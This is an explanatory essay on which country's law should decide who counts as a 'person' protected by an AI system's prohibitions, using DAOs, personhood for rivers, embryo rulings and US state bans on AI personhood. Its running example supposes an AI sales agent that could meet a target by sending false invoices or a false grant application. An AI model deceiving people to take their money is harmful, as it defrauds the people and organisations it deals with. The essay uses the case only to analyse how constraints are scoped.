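# Which country's law should decide who counts as a person under an AI system's prohibitions

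## Legal persons, AI constraints and the choice of a legal system

A legal person is anything that a legal system treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. This includes human beings, whom lawyers call natural persons, as well as companies, universities, foundations and states. A company can own a warehouse and sue a supplier over a late delivery, and it still owns the warehouse after all its shareholders have sold their shares.

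Developers can build prohibitions into AI systems, and many of these concern the treatment of others, such as "never take money from a person by deception". If "person" means "legal person", the prohibition protects whoever the law counts as a person, which differs from place to place. New Zealand has made a river a legal person. The Marshall Islands lets people register a company managed by software. American states have had wide freedom to settle the legal status of embryos since 2022, when the US Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion. An AI agent that works across borders therefore needs a way to determine which jurisdiction's law decides who is a person.

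### Where the status comes from

The classic definition comes from the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who wrote that a person in the technical sense is "a subject of legal rights and duties" (quoted in Legal Theory Lexicon, 2004). The philosopher John Dewey went further in 1926, writing that "person" might legally mean "whatever the law makes it mean" and that its sense in psychology or morals was irrelevant (quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons*, 2026).

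Neither formula settles which country's law applies. In *Legal Personhood*, the Helsinki legal philosopher Kurki writes that legal persons hold rights or duties, or at least can hold rights, "under some legal system". Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, reviews the rival theories of the corporation and reaches the same practical conclusion, that recognition "remains in the gift of the state".

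*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes companies, which the law constitutes, from human beings, whom it merely recognizes. A court can dissolve a company, which then no longer exists as a legal person. If a state fails to register a birth, there is still a human being on its territory, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to "recognition everywhere as a person before the law". States have not always honoured this principle. Local law withheld much of the status of a legal person from slaves and, in many countries, from married women.

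Kurki (2022), in *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, argues that a legislature cannot make just anything a legal person. On this account, a legal person must at least be capable of being wronged, which requires having a stake in how its life goes. A river has no such stake, so a statute that calls a river a person creates a useful fiction. Kurki accepts that such statutes are valid law, and distinguishes the judge, who has to find out what follows from the statute, from the philosopher, who asks what the arrangement really is. An AI constraint that refers to legal persons puts the AI system in the judge's position. If the statute gives the river rights, the constraint covers the river, even if its personhood is a fiction. A designer who finds that absurd has a reason to define the protected beings without mentioning law.

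### A status that comes in parts

Kurki compares legal personhood to ownership, which many theorists describe as a bundle of separate rights. Legal personhood includes protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, standing in court, the status of victim in criminal law, the power to make contracts, and responsibility for crimes. An adult of sound mind normally has all of these. A baby can own a house and sue through a representative, but cannot sign a contract or be held responsible for a crime. American slaves before the Civil War were property for most purposes, yet they could stand trial and appeal a conviction. Criminal law can also protect beings that are not legal persons. Kurki reads Finnish criminal law as protecting human beings, artificial persons, foetuses and animals, although Western legal systems do not usually treat animals as legal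 persons.

Courts have sometimes applied a stricter test. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person on the ground that persons have both rights and duties. Kurki points out that babies fail this test, which is why the definition at the head of the section uses "rights or duties". The words "in its own name" keep the definition from being too broad. An animal welfare statute may protect a dog, but it does not normally let anyone sue or hold property in the dog's name.

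A New York judge held in 2015 that the law sorts entities in an "all-or-nothing" fashion. Alexander and colleagues think that hybrid categories make law incoherent, and their main evidence is slavery. They may be right about how a legal system ought to be built, but an AI system has to act under the laws that exist, and for that it is more useful to treat personhood as a bundle of separate legal attributes. A prohibition on taking money depends mostly on whether the victim can own money and whether the law treats the taking as a wrong to that victim. Whether the victim can marry or stand trial is irrelevant.

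### AI constraints and their protected classes

An AI constraint is a prohibition built into an AI system, which the system must respect whatever its instructions or goals. The constraint's protected class is the set of beings and entities that it forbids the AI to wrong. A designer may define deception precisely but not fully specify the protected class, leaving open whether deceiving a charity, a city council or another company's AI agent breaks the rule.

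One reason to let the law decide who counts as a person is that the prohibited conduct often presupposes law anyway. Money belongs to someone only under property rules, and those rules already contain a list of possible owners. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act includes among the risks of the most advanced models conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it. Theft requires an owner, so the statute relies on the law's list of owners without writing it out. It is much less clear which country's list applies when the model acts abroad.

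The law has also long had answers for awkward cases, such as a company with one shareholder or a child with an inheritance, which a designer writing a new definition would have to work through again. For companies, there is usually a public register that an AI agent could search. There is also a political reason, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) gives for using law in AI design generally. Developers write their own behavioural rules with little public input, whereas democratic law is made through a process that the public can hold to account.

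The drawback is that the developer gives up control over who belongs to the protected class. Alexander and colleagues found that, as of 2025, AI systems were legal objects wherever the law had ruled on the matter. If an AI agent tricks another out of funds, the legal victim is therefore the owner of the funds, not the tricked agent. A single state could change this for AI systems under its own law, and Chesterman expects that other states would probably recognize the new kind of person. A vote in one state's parliament could then expand the protected class of an AI system in Munich or Nairobi, even if the system's developer and users had no say in that vote.

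### Conflict of laws and connecting factors

Courts have long used the rules of conflict of laws, also called private international law, to choose between legal systems. If a tourist from Poland breaks a shop window in Italy and the shopkeeper sues in Poland, the Polish court will normally apply Italian law because the damage happened in Italy. The place of the harm is the connecting factor, which is the fact that links a question to a legal system. Other common connecting factors are a company's place of registration, a person's nationality or habitual residence, and the place where a contract is to be performed.

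One lawsuit can raise several questions, each with its own connecting factor. If the shop belongs to a company, the Polish court may also have to decide whether that company exists and can sue. Many courts would apply the law of the place where the company is registered, which might be Luxembourg. Italian law on broken windows does not settle this question. So the law that determines whether the company is a legal person can differ from the law that determines whether anyone has wronged it.

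Kolt and colleagues treat the choice of jurisdiction for an AI system as a design decision. They list possible links to a jurisdiction: where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is located, and where the people affected by its actions are. They also ask who should have the authority to choose among these links, and name legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates. Their question is which law an AI system should obey, which is a little different from asking whom the system must not wrong. An agent could obey German law in everything it does and still use Marshall Islands law to determine whether its counterparty is a person, much as the Polish court might look to Luxembourg law.

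### The running example

A Californian company builds an AI agent, and a German firm deploys it to handle sales and payments. A constraint forbids the agent to take money from a person by deception. The agent could meet its sales target by sending false invoices, and there are four possible victims.

One is a DAO (decentralized autonomous organization), a group that holds assets and makes decisions through software on a blockchain, which is a shared public record of transactions. Its founders registered it as a limited liability company (LLC) under the Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022*, and it has existed in law since they filed its certificate. Marshall Islands law would allow the software to manage the organization, but in this example the members manage it by voting. The false invoice therefore deceives human beings, and the example doesn't depend on whether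 a program can be deceived.

Another DAO runs a copy of the same code, with as many members and as much money, but nobody has registered it anywhere. It counts as a DAO only under some statutes. The Bahamas' *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations Act, 2026* defines a DAO by how it works, as an organization that has no central entity and operates through smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain. Under the Marshall Islands statute, a DAO is a company formed under that statute, so the unregistered group is not one.

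The Whanganui River in New Zealand differs from the other examples because it has no members. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* makes it a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua. An office of two people acts in its name, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and one on behalf of the Crown. The office also administers a fund for the river's health and well-being. The parliamentary commentary on the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* describes a contestable fund of $30 million, to which groups apply for grants. In this case, the agent would send a false grant application instead of an invoice.

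The last possible victim is a refugee with some savings and no passport, birth certificate or residence permit. Nobody doubts that the refugee is a human being, but an AI agent would have no document to check.

The two DAOs differ only in that one is registered, so comparing them tests how much weight registration should carry. If the unregistered DAO is not a person, its money may still belong to its members, who are persons, and the constraint could then protect the funds through them. The river case is similar. Alexander and colleagues say that the legal person is an organization of human beings with duties towards the river, while Kurki thinks that the office represents the sentient beings who depend on it. On either view, the false application could still wrong somebody. It is therefore worth asking of any rule both whether it protects the entity itself and whether it protects the people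 behind it.

### Five candidate rules

Let P(J,t) be the set of persons under legal system J at time t. J can be the legal system of a country, or of a state within a federation where the states' laws differ. Let x be a possible victim and a the act the AI system is considering. C(x) is the legal system that created x, and G(a) is the legal system that governs the act. T is a test that refers to no legal system, such as whether x can suffer.

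| Rule | x belongs to the protected class if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Creation rule | the system that created x counts x as a person | x ∈ P(C(x),t) |
| Conduct rule | the system that governs the AI's act counts x as a person | x ∈ P(G(a),t) |
| Any-system rule | at least one legal system counts x as a person | x ∈ P(J,t) for some J |
| Every-system rule | all legal systems count x as a person | x ∈ P(J,t) for all J |
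| Status-free rule | x meets a test that mentions no legal system | T(x) |

The table is an analytical device that extends the choice-of-law question to the protected class. Applying the conduct rule requires first choosing a connecting factor, because G(a) depends on it. The developer's location points to California and the deployer's to Germany, while the place of the harm may point to another jurisdiction for each victim.

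Of the four rules that refer to law, the every-system rule by definition gives the narrowest class of persons and the any-system rule the widest. Anything that every legal system counts as a person is also a person under the law that created it, if there is one, and under the law that governs the act. Anything that either of those laws counts as a person is a person under at least one system. Adding a legal system to the list can only enlarge the any-system class and only shrink the every-system class, so one state with an unusually broad or narrow definition of a person can change who is included. Both rules therefore need a decision about which bodies count as legal systems. The status-free class has no fixed place in this order. A test of sentience, for example, would admit many animals that most legal systems leave out, and would exclude a registered company unless the test were applied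 to its members.

The date t matters because the kinds of person that a country's law recognizes can change. The Marshall Islands statute that created the DAO LLC took effect in November 2022, so a developer who listed the kinds of person under Marshall Islands law in 2021 would not have included it. A constraint can set t to the date when the developer finished the system or to the date of each act.

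The creation rule does not cover the refugee, because no legal system created the refugee and C(x) therefore has no value. The rule could use nationality instead, but some refugees are stateless, and others have fled the state whose law would then decide whether they count. The simplest repair is to include all human beings in the class, whatever their legal status, and keep C(x) for organizations, which makes the rule a mixed one.

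## How legal personhood differs between countries and states

Legal systems disagree about whether DAOs, rivers, embryos and AI systems are persons, but rarely about whether human beings or ordinary companies are. For DAOs, they differ mostly in what a group has to do before the law treats it as a person. Courts on one side of a border may recognize a river as a person while courts on the other side do not. No country has clearly made an AI system a person, and several American states have passed laws to prevent this.

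### Four legal forms for DAOs

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model commercial laws for states to adopt. Its *Exploratory work on decentralized autonomous organizations* (2026) compares four legal forms that lawmakers wrote with DAOs in mind. Two come from Wyoming, one from the Marshall Islands and one from Ras Al Khaimah, one of the United Arab Emirates.

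| Legal form | Start of legal existence | Main conditions | Events that can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO LLC (2021) | Filing of articles of organization | An agent in Wyoming who accepts legal documents; upgradable code if software manages the company | Members' vote, a year without activity, or a state order if the DAO has no lawful purpose |
| Wyoming nonprofit association (2024) | Fulfilment of the statutory conditions, with no incorporation filing | At least 100 members; a nonprofit purpose | Members' vote, a court order, or a fall below 100 members |
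| Marshall Islands DAO LLC (2022) | Filing of a certificate of formation | At least one member; a registered agent in the country | Members' vote, a trigger in the code, or the registrar's order if the DAO has no lawful purpose or no natural person controls it |
| Ras Al Khaimah DAO Association (2024) | Registration and a licence | A nonprofit purpose; open-source code on a blockchain that anyone can join | Voluntary dissolution, a court order, or removal by the registrar |

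Whether a group qualifies as a legal person can depend on where it tries to register. For example, a trading club might have 40 members, share its profits and run on code that nobody can change. It could register in the Marshall Islands, which requires only one member and allows a DAO to work for profit. It could not register in Ras Al Khaimah because it distributes profits. Wyoming's nonprofit act would exclude it for that reason and because it has too few members. Wyoming's LLC supplement would accept it if its members managed it, but not if the unchangeable code did.

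Wyoming's nonprofit act departs furthest from ordinary company law, because a group becomes a legal person by meeting certain conditions and choosing to come under the act, without needing an entry in a corporate register. Its rules can consist partly of established practice, and it does not have to keep a complete list of members outside the blockchain. An outsider may therefore struggle to tell whether it has the required 100 members, because a public ledger shows wallets and one person can hold several. The association dissolves automatically if its membership falls below 100, so a single departure could trigger its dissolution.

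The LLC statutes of Wyoming and the Marshall Islands are closely related but differ over human control. The Marshall Islands act allows software to manage a DAO, but the registrar can dissolve the DAO if no natural person controls it any longer. The act does not define control. A founder who can still replace the code presumably has it, but it is unclear whether someone who can only switch the software off does. A DAO that loses its last human controller remains a legal person until the registrar dissolves it. The Wyoming grounds for dissolution that UNCITRAL lists include a year of inactivity but not loss of human control, so a DAO that kept trading with nobody in charge could apparently continue to exist there.

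The two statutes also rank code and documents in opposite order. In Wyoming, the smart contract mostly prevails over the articles of organization, which prevail over the members' operating agreement. In the Marshall Islands, the certificate of formation or the company agreement overrides the smart contract. Suppose a DAO's code automatically pays any invoice under $10,000, but its written agreement requires a members' vote. If the AI agent in the running example sends a false invoice for $9,000, the payment follows the organization's rules under Wyoming law but breaks them under Marshall Islands law. This could affect whether the agent deceived anyone, because under Wyoming law the payment didn't require a decision by a person whom the invoice could mislead.

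Ras Al Khaimah supervises its DAOs more closely. Each needs a council to represent it to outsiders and must submit a legal opinion and a security audit to the registrar when it issues tokens. If a DAO dissolves and nobody restores it, its remaining assets pass to the emirate's government. An agent that obtained those assets by fraud a week after the dissolution might therefore wrong the government.

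A company from outside an American state normally obtains a certificate of authority before doing business there. Wyoming's secretary of state is not allowed to issue one to a DAO formed outside the state, so the Marshall Islands DAO in the running example could not get one. That would not make it a nonperson in Wyoming, because American courts generally treat a company without a certificate as an existing company that has broken a licensing rule. The refusal therefore does not settle who owned the money that the agent took.

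### Certified software and borrowed legal forms

Under a 2018 act, Malta's Digital Innovation Authority can certify a DAO as an "innovative technology arrangement" after an audit of the system. Certification is voluntary and does not give the DAO legal personality or the capacity to act. If the software has no legal organization behind it, the authority issues the certificate in the names of the applicant and a registered technical administrator. An AI agent that found a DAO in Malta's records would have evidence that the DAO's code had been examined, but would still need to find out whether the DAO was a legal person.

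Many DAOs use legal forms that predate them. In the Cayman Islands they often operate through a foundation company, which can continue without members once it has been formed. In Estonia they can use an ordinary private limited company. A Swiss association with a non-commercial purpose becomes a legal person when its members adopt written statutes setting out its purpose, resources and organization. It doesn't need to register, so a DAO with suitable written rules might be a Swiss legal person without filing anything.

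UNCITRAL concludes that no jurisdiction has yet made DAOs a wholly new kind of legal person. Legislators have fitted them into existing types, mostly LLCs, foundations and associations, and have adapted the rules on voting, liability and records. Wyoming's LLC supplement and the Marshall Islands act clearly fit this conclusion, since both define the DAO as an LLC. Ras Al Khaimah's DAO Association is harder to reconcile with it, since UNCITRAL describes it in the same review as a bespoke form that adapts no existing corporate or associative structure.

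Utah raises a similar difficulty. In a memorandum to a committee of the Wyoming legislature, *Comparison of Utah, New Hampshire, and Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organizations Legislation*, Nord (2023) said that Utah's 2023 act recognized DAOs as distinct corporate entities, but also described a Utah DAO as the legal equivalent of an LLC. The act borrows from a model law by the Coalition of Automated Legal Applications (COALA), an expert group, under which a DAO can form by going live on a public blockchain and publishing its rules. Utah added a check by a state office and required at least one founder to disclose their identity.

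Whether these forms count as new depends on how one classifies them. A DAO Association in Ras Al Khaimah has an unusual internal structure, but to outsiders it works much like a company because it owns assets, makes contracts and shields its members from its debts. This makes UNCITRAL's finding useful for an AI constraint, since a foreign court, or an AI system reasoning like one, can usually treat a registered DAO as some kind of foreign company without inventing a category. The finding is less useful for a group that no statute has made an organization. UNCITRAL's draft model law is partly a response to that gap.

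### DAOs that have registered nowhere

Nord cites COALA's view that the vast majority of DAOs are unregistered and have an ambiguous legal status. American courts have had to classify some of them after the fact, usually because of a lawsuit.

In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO over software that let people make leveraged trades in cryptocurrency. According to the regulator, the founders had run the software through an LLC, then told users that handing it to a DAO would protect it from enforcement. A federal court in California held that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, meaning a group of people who pursue a common purpose without incorporating, and that the regulator could sue it by name. In 2023 the court found that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act and imposed a penalty of about $644,000. This was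 a default judgment because the DAO had not defended the case, so it is weaker authority than a ruling made after full argument.

Lido DAO runs a service for staking, in which people lock up cryptocurrency to help operate a blockchain and earn rewards. An investor who lost money on its tokens sued the DAO and several investment firms that held large numbers of them. In November 2024 another judge of the same federal court let the claims against most of the firms proceed. The judge held that the investor had plausibly alleged that Lido DAO was a general partnership, which can arise without registration when people carry on a business together for profit. General partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts, so the classification worried other token holders. The ruling did not settle what Lido DAO is, because at that early stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations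 are true.

In both cases the court considered whether someone could hold the DAO or its members liable. A constraint against taking money by deception depends instead on whether the DAO can be a victim. Under California law it probably can, whether it is classified as a partnership, which is an entity distinct from its partners, or as an unincorporated association, which can hold property in its own name.

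English law, by contrast, does not treat an ordinary partnership or an unincorporated association as a person separate from its members. In Scotland, a partnership is a legal person. If courts classified the unregistered DAO in the running example as a partnership, it would be a legal person in Los Angeles and Edinburgh but not in London.

These differences affect the creation rule. The rule can cover partnerships and associations that come into existence under a state's general law, although it seems to favour registered organizations because registration identifies the legal system that created them. Members in six countries may have formed an unregistered DAO without choosing any law, so several legal systems could be said to have created it or to have declined to. The value of C(x) is then in dispute, even though the group's code and membership are public.

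### Rivers and a lagoon

The Whanganui River can own property under New Zealand's 2017 act, which transferred the Crown's share of the riverbed to the river. A 2022 Spanish law made a legal person of the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon on Spain's south-eastern coast, together with its basin. The rights it lists are ecological, such as the rights to existence, protection and restoration. Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2024.

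The two laws also differ over who may represent the water. The Whanganui has its two-person office, while anyone may bring a claim on behalf of the Mar Menor. The Spanish law gives the lagoon many more potential defenders, but an AI agent could more easily identify the Whanganui's representative. The difference in their rights matters more for a prohibition on taking money. The Whanganui can clearly own what the agent takes, but in the Spanish case someone would have to check whether the money belonged to the lagoon or to a public body that cared for it.

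A river's legal status can change at a border, as it did with the Ganges. In March 2017 the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and its tributary the Yamuna legal persons with the status of minors, and appointed state and national officials as their guardians. The state government appealed. The rivers also flow through other states, where Uttarakhand's officials had no authority, and it was unclear whether the guardians would have to compensate people for flood damage. India's Supreme Court stayed the order in July 2017.

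In 2019, Bangladesh's High Court declared all the country's rivers legal persons in a case about encroachment on the Turag, a river near Dhaka. It made the National River Conservation Commission their guardian, and the country's highest appeal court largely upheld the ruling the following year. The ruling covers the lower Ganges, most of which Bangladeshis call the Padma, so the river is a legal person in Bangladesh but has no effective claim to personhood upstream in India.

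An AI constraint that protected "the Ganges" would therefore have to specify which stretch it meant. The creation rule could protect the river in Bangladesh, because the Bangladeshi courts granted it legal personhood there. The rule would give no clear result for the Indian stretch, where a court granted personhood and a higher court suspended it without a final ruling. The date in P(J,t) also matters, because a constraint would include the Indian Ganges under the law as it stood in May 2017 but not under the law of August 2017.

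### Laws that forbid personhood

Some American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to certain entities. Idaho passed the first such statute in March 2022, ruling out personhood in the state for artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reconstructs the statute's history from committee hearings. The original bill excluded "animals" and "inanimate objects" without qualification, although human beings are animals and a corporation is arguably an inanimate object. Within a week, the sponsor introduced a new version that added "nonhuman" and a clause preserving the status of organizations that Idaho law had recognized before July 1, 2022.

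That clause might protect only the organizations that existed on the cut-off date, or every kind of organization that Idaho law had recognized by then. The second reading is far more plausible, since the first would cast doubt on every company formed later. Under the second reading, a Marshall Islands DAO could rely on being an LLC, even though the act that governs it took effect in November 2022.

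The sponsor also had a conflict-of-laws worry, that a status granted under foreign law could travel with its holder, as it would under the creation rule. The sponsor told a House committee that another country had granted personhood to an orangutan and that this status was supposed to follow the animal to Florida. The story was presumably about Sandra, whom a Buenos Aires judge described as a non-human person in 2015 and who moved to a Florida sanctuary in 2019. Liebman calls the examples that the bills' supporters used apocryphal.

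The ban in Utah's code, in force since May 2024, is broader. It forbids any court, legislative body or rule-making agency in the state to grant or recognize legal personhood for artificial intelligence, a body of water, land, a plant, a nonhuman animal or various other things. Opponents told legislators that the ban would block personhood for the Great Salt Lake, and a student cited a survey in which 60 percent of Utah residents supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting it. A salt lagoon in Spain has the legal personhood that Utah's ban denies to any salt lake in the state.

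The word "recognize" could stop a Utah court from giving effect to another country's decision. Suppose the Whanganui River sued in Salt Lake City over the false grant application in the running example. The defendant would argue that the court must treat the river as a body of water without standing. The river's lawyers could reply that Utah's code defines legal personhood as rights and obligations "under the laws of this state", and that the river's rights come from New Zealand law. The defendant could then say that the right to sue in a Utah court is a right under Utah law. The text gives some support to both sides. The dispute does not matter under the every-system rule, which excludes the Whanganui because Utah's own law does not count rivers as persons.

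According to Liebman, the ban's sponsor told a Senate committee that it identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it". But the ban's text does not list companies among the excluded entities, and its definition of legal personhood expressly covers the rights of persons other than individuals. Liebman concludes more broadly that these statutes fit neither of the main theories of legal personhood, because they exclude some nonhuman entities and leave corporations alone for political reasons. This conclusion criticizes the legislators' reasoning, but a court or an AI system applying the statutes would still have to follow the distinction they make.

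The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that litigates for animals, brought a constitutional challenge to Utah's ban in January 2025. Davis, writing for the group, quotes its complaint, in which it calls the law "a legislative attempt to mandate legal conclusions". In March 2025, the state asked the court to dismiss the case. A ruling for the group would restore the courts' power to decide such cases, but would not itself make an animal, a lake or an AI system a person.

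### How far the bans had spread by late 2026

According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 states had introduced bills to ban AI personhood since 2022, and four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) had enacted bans by September 2026. If a ban means a law that forbids courts to recognize a new kind of person, North Dakota should not be counted. Its 2023 bill began as a prohibition that would have covered even corporations and government bodies. As Liebman explains, the legislature removed the prohibition before passing the bill and left a general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes.

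Tennessee's law, from April 2026, works similarly. According to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, it clarifies that "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, an algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine. Unlike the Idaho and Utah laws, it does not list rivers or animals among its exclusions. The law governs how courts read Tennessee's statutes, but it doesn't settle whether a judge could recognize an AI system as a person for some purpose outside them.

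Other bills have made less progress. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) noted a favourable "do pass" report in April. AI Frontiers' September list of enacted laws did not include the bill. Eger (2026) reported in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* that most of the state's AI bills had stalled that session.

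The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. On November 9, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that the legislature was unlikely to pass AI rules before its December deadline. A Wisconsin bill that would also have barred AI systems from marrying did not become law. James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky state representative had announced a bill in September to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability.

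A legislature can normally repeal a ban on AI personhood that an earlier one enacted, even where the statute purports to bind the legislature itself, as Utah's does. The Regulatory Review article therefore overstates the bans' effect when it argues that every such law closes the question permanently. The bans mainly take away judges' power to extend personhood case by case. AI Frontiers makes this point and adds that the laws have little immediate impact, because AI systems already lack legal rights and duties.

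Liebman knows of only one apparent exception. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but the government never released documents to support this, and the announcement was probably a publicity stunt. Four of the five candidate rules therefore give the same result for AI systems today. The fifth, the status-free rule, could include an AI system that met its test. If a country later made AI systems persons, the existing bans would immediately conflict with that country's law.

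The bans also have little effect on companies run by AI. AI Frontiers points out that they do not address whether something that is not a person may run a corporation. Linda Halsey, whose 2024 article Liebman cites, argued that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the corporate status of AI-run companies. Utah recognized DAOs as the equivalent of LLCs from January 2024 and banned personhood for AI four months later. An AI agent that takes money from a Utah DAO may therefore be taking it from a legal person, even if an AI system makes most of that DAO's decisions.

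### Embryos in Alabama

In February 2024 the Supreme Court of Alabama held that frozen embryos are children under the state's Wrongful Death of a Minor Act. Several couples had sued a fertility clinic after a hospital patient entered its storage area and dropped their embryos on the floor. The court found no exception in the act for embryos outside the womb. Some clinics then suspended treatment, and within three weeks the legislature gave providers immunity from lawsuits and prosecution without settling whether an embryo is a child.

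The decision gave embryos one element of legal personhood, which is that they could be victims under a particular statute. A constraint against killing a person might therefore apply to them, for example if an AI system controlled the temperature of a clinic's storage tanks, though a constraint against taking money rarely would. If the conduct rule followed the place of the harm, the system's duties could change when the parents moved their embryos from Alabama to New York, where the highest court refused in 1972 to treat fetuses as legal persons. Liebman cites a count of 36 fetal personhood bills since the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling, at least six of which have passed.

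### Entities and jurisdictions compared

| Entity | Treated as a person | Not treated as a person | Partial or unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAO registered under a DAO statute | Marshall Islands, Wyoming, Ras Al Khaimah and Utah, each for DAOs under its own statute | Malta, if the DAO has only a technology certificate | Wyoming, for DAOs from elsewhere: no permission to do business, but they may still exist in law |
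| Unregistered DAO | Wyoming, if it meets the conditions of the nonprofit act; Switzerland, if it qualifies as an association | England, if it is a partnership or an unincorporated association | California: one court ruling for an association, one early ruling for a partnership |
| River or lagoon | New Zealand (Whanganui), Spain (Mar Menor), Bangladesh (all rivers) | Idaho, Utah | India: order on the Ganges stayed since 2017 |
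| AI system | No clear case | Idaho, Utah; Tennessee, in its statutes | Saudi Arabia: an undocumented grant of citizenship to one robot |
| Nonhuman animal | Argentina, in a ruling on one orangutan | Idaho, Utah | Utah's ban faced a constitutional challenge in 2025 |
| Frozen embryo | Alabama, as a child under its wrongful death statute | New York, going by its 1972 ruling on fetuses | Alabama: clinics have immunity, and the legislature left the embryo's status open |

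## Following the law that created the entity

Under the creation rule, the law that created an entity determines whether it is a person. Courts in England, the United States and many other countries already treat companies this way, an approach lawyers call the incorporation theory. The law under which a company was formed determines whether it exists, and usually also who may act for it and whether its members must pay its debts. English courts therefore recognize a company formed in Delaware, even if English law would have required different paperwork to form it.

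One argument for following home law is that a company keeps the same legal status everywhere, even when its goods or managers cross a border. If every country applied only its own test, a company could own a warehouse in one country and have no legal existence in the next, and its suppliers would not know whether their contracts bound anyone. Home law is also easy to identify, because founders normally form a company by an entry in a public register. Finally, a court that follows home law doesn't have to judge another state's choice of legal forms. Lawyers call this deference comity, the practice of giving effect to another state's law out of respect and convenience, without being bound to.

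### From a Georgia bank to the modern rule

In the 1830s the agent of the Bank of Augusta, a Georgia bank, bought a bill of exchange, a written order to pay money at a later date, in Mobile, Alabama. Joseph Earle, a citizen of Alabama, had endorsed the bill for $6,000, which made him liable if the firm that owed the money didn't pay. The firm didn't pay, and the bank sued Earle. The lower court ruled for him because it thought that a Georgia bank could not lawfully buy bills in Alabama. According to the Federal Judicial Center, supporters of states' rights welcomed this ruling, which also threatened interstate commerce. The US Supreme Court reversed the ruling in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839).

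Chief Justice Roger Taney accepted, in an opinion reproduced on the legal website Justia, that a corporation exists only by force of the law that made it and "must dwell in the place of its creation". But human beings make contracts through agents in places they never visit, and Taney saw no reason a corporation could not do the same if the other state acknowledged its existence. American states routinely acknowledged each other's companies, letting them sue, borrow and sell insurance. Alabama could refuse, but it had to make the refusal known, and Taney found no clear refusal in its constitution or statutes.

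The bank's lawyers had also suggested looking through the corporation to its members and giving it the rights they held as citizens of Georgia. Taney rejected this, reasoning that the contract belonged to the corporation and not to its members. If the members wanted the rights of citizens for their company's contracts, they would also have to accept the liabilities of citizens, and each shareholder would then owe the bank's debts in full.

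Under Taney's rule, a foreign company gets its legal existence from its home state, but it needs the host state's permission for every power it uses there. The host state can give that permission by silence. New York, for example, had forbidden banks chartered in other states to keep offices there for discounting notes. Such a bank was still a person in New York, and presumably stealing from it there was still theft. Wyoming's refusal to let foreign DAOs do business in the state works the same way.

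The rule is older in England, where the House of Lords (1991) traced it to 1728, when the Dutch West India Company won a case after producing the document that had incorporated it under Dutch law. The Lords were deciding whether the Arab Monetary Fund could sue its former director-general, who had allegedly stolen about $50 million. Twenty Arab states and Palestine had set up the fund by treaty, but English courts cannot enforce a treaty that Parliament has not made part of English law. The Court of Appeal had dismissed the claim, holding that the fund lacked capacity to sue. The Lords allowed it because the United Arab Emirates, where the fund had its head office, had given the fund legal personality by decree. The decree made the fund similar to an ordinary foreign company.

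The banks accused of laundering the money argued that each signatory had created its own fund, so there were 21 funds and nobody could say which one had lost the $50 million. Lord Templeman replied that there was one head office, one board and one director-general, and so one fund. He added that more than $235 million was held in the fund's name in London and had to belong to somebody. The trial judge had said the doctrine's purpose was to avoid the inconvenience of "legal entities which exist in one country but not in another".

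The doctrine extends beyond companies. Templeman relied on a 1947 Australian case about a four-person committee that a South Australian statute had allowed to hold property and sue in its collective name. The committee was not a corporation, but Australia's High Court held that other states should recognize it as a legal entity. By the same reasoning, a court outside Wyoming could recognize one of that state's nonprofit associations.

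A foreign court also has to decide whose laws count. English judges traditionally recognized companies only from states that the British government recognized. Parliament relaxed this with the Foreign Corporations Act 1991, which also covers companies from other territories if a settled court system applies the law there. A company from Taiwan can therefore sue in London. The creation rule does not cover states. In 2023 Ukraine argued that its own constitution and laws limited its capacity to borrow, but the UK Supreme Court held that Ukraine's personality in English law came from Britain's recognition of it, according to the Australian bar journal Hearsay. An AI constraint that used the creation rule would therefore need to list states separately.

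### A ruined temple in an English court

The Georgia bank resembled the banks Alabama already had, but the claimant in *Bumper Development v. Commissioner of Police* was a kind of entity that did not exist in English law. Davis (1997) recounts the case in *Lives of Indian Images*. In 1976 Ramamurti, a man in Pathur, a village in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu with a ruined temple, dug up a medieval bronze of the god Siva there. Dealers passed the statue along until it disappeared in Bombay. In 1982 a London dealer sold a bronze Siva with an invented history to the Bumper Development Corporation. The police seized it after the company's chairman, Robert Borden, had taken it to the British Museum for restoration, and the company went to court to get it back.

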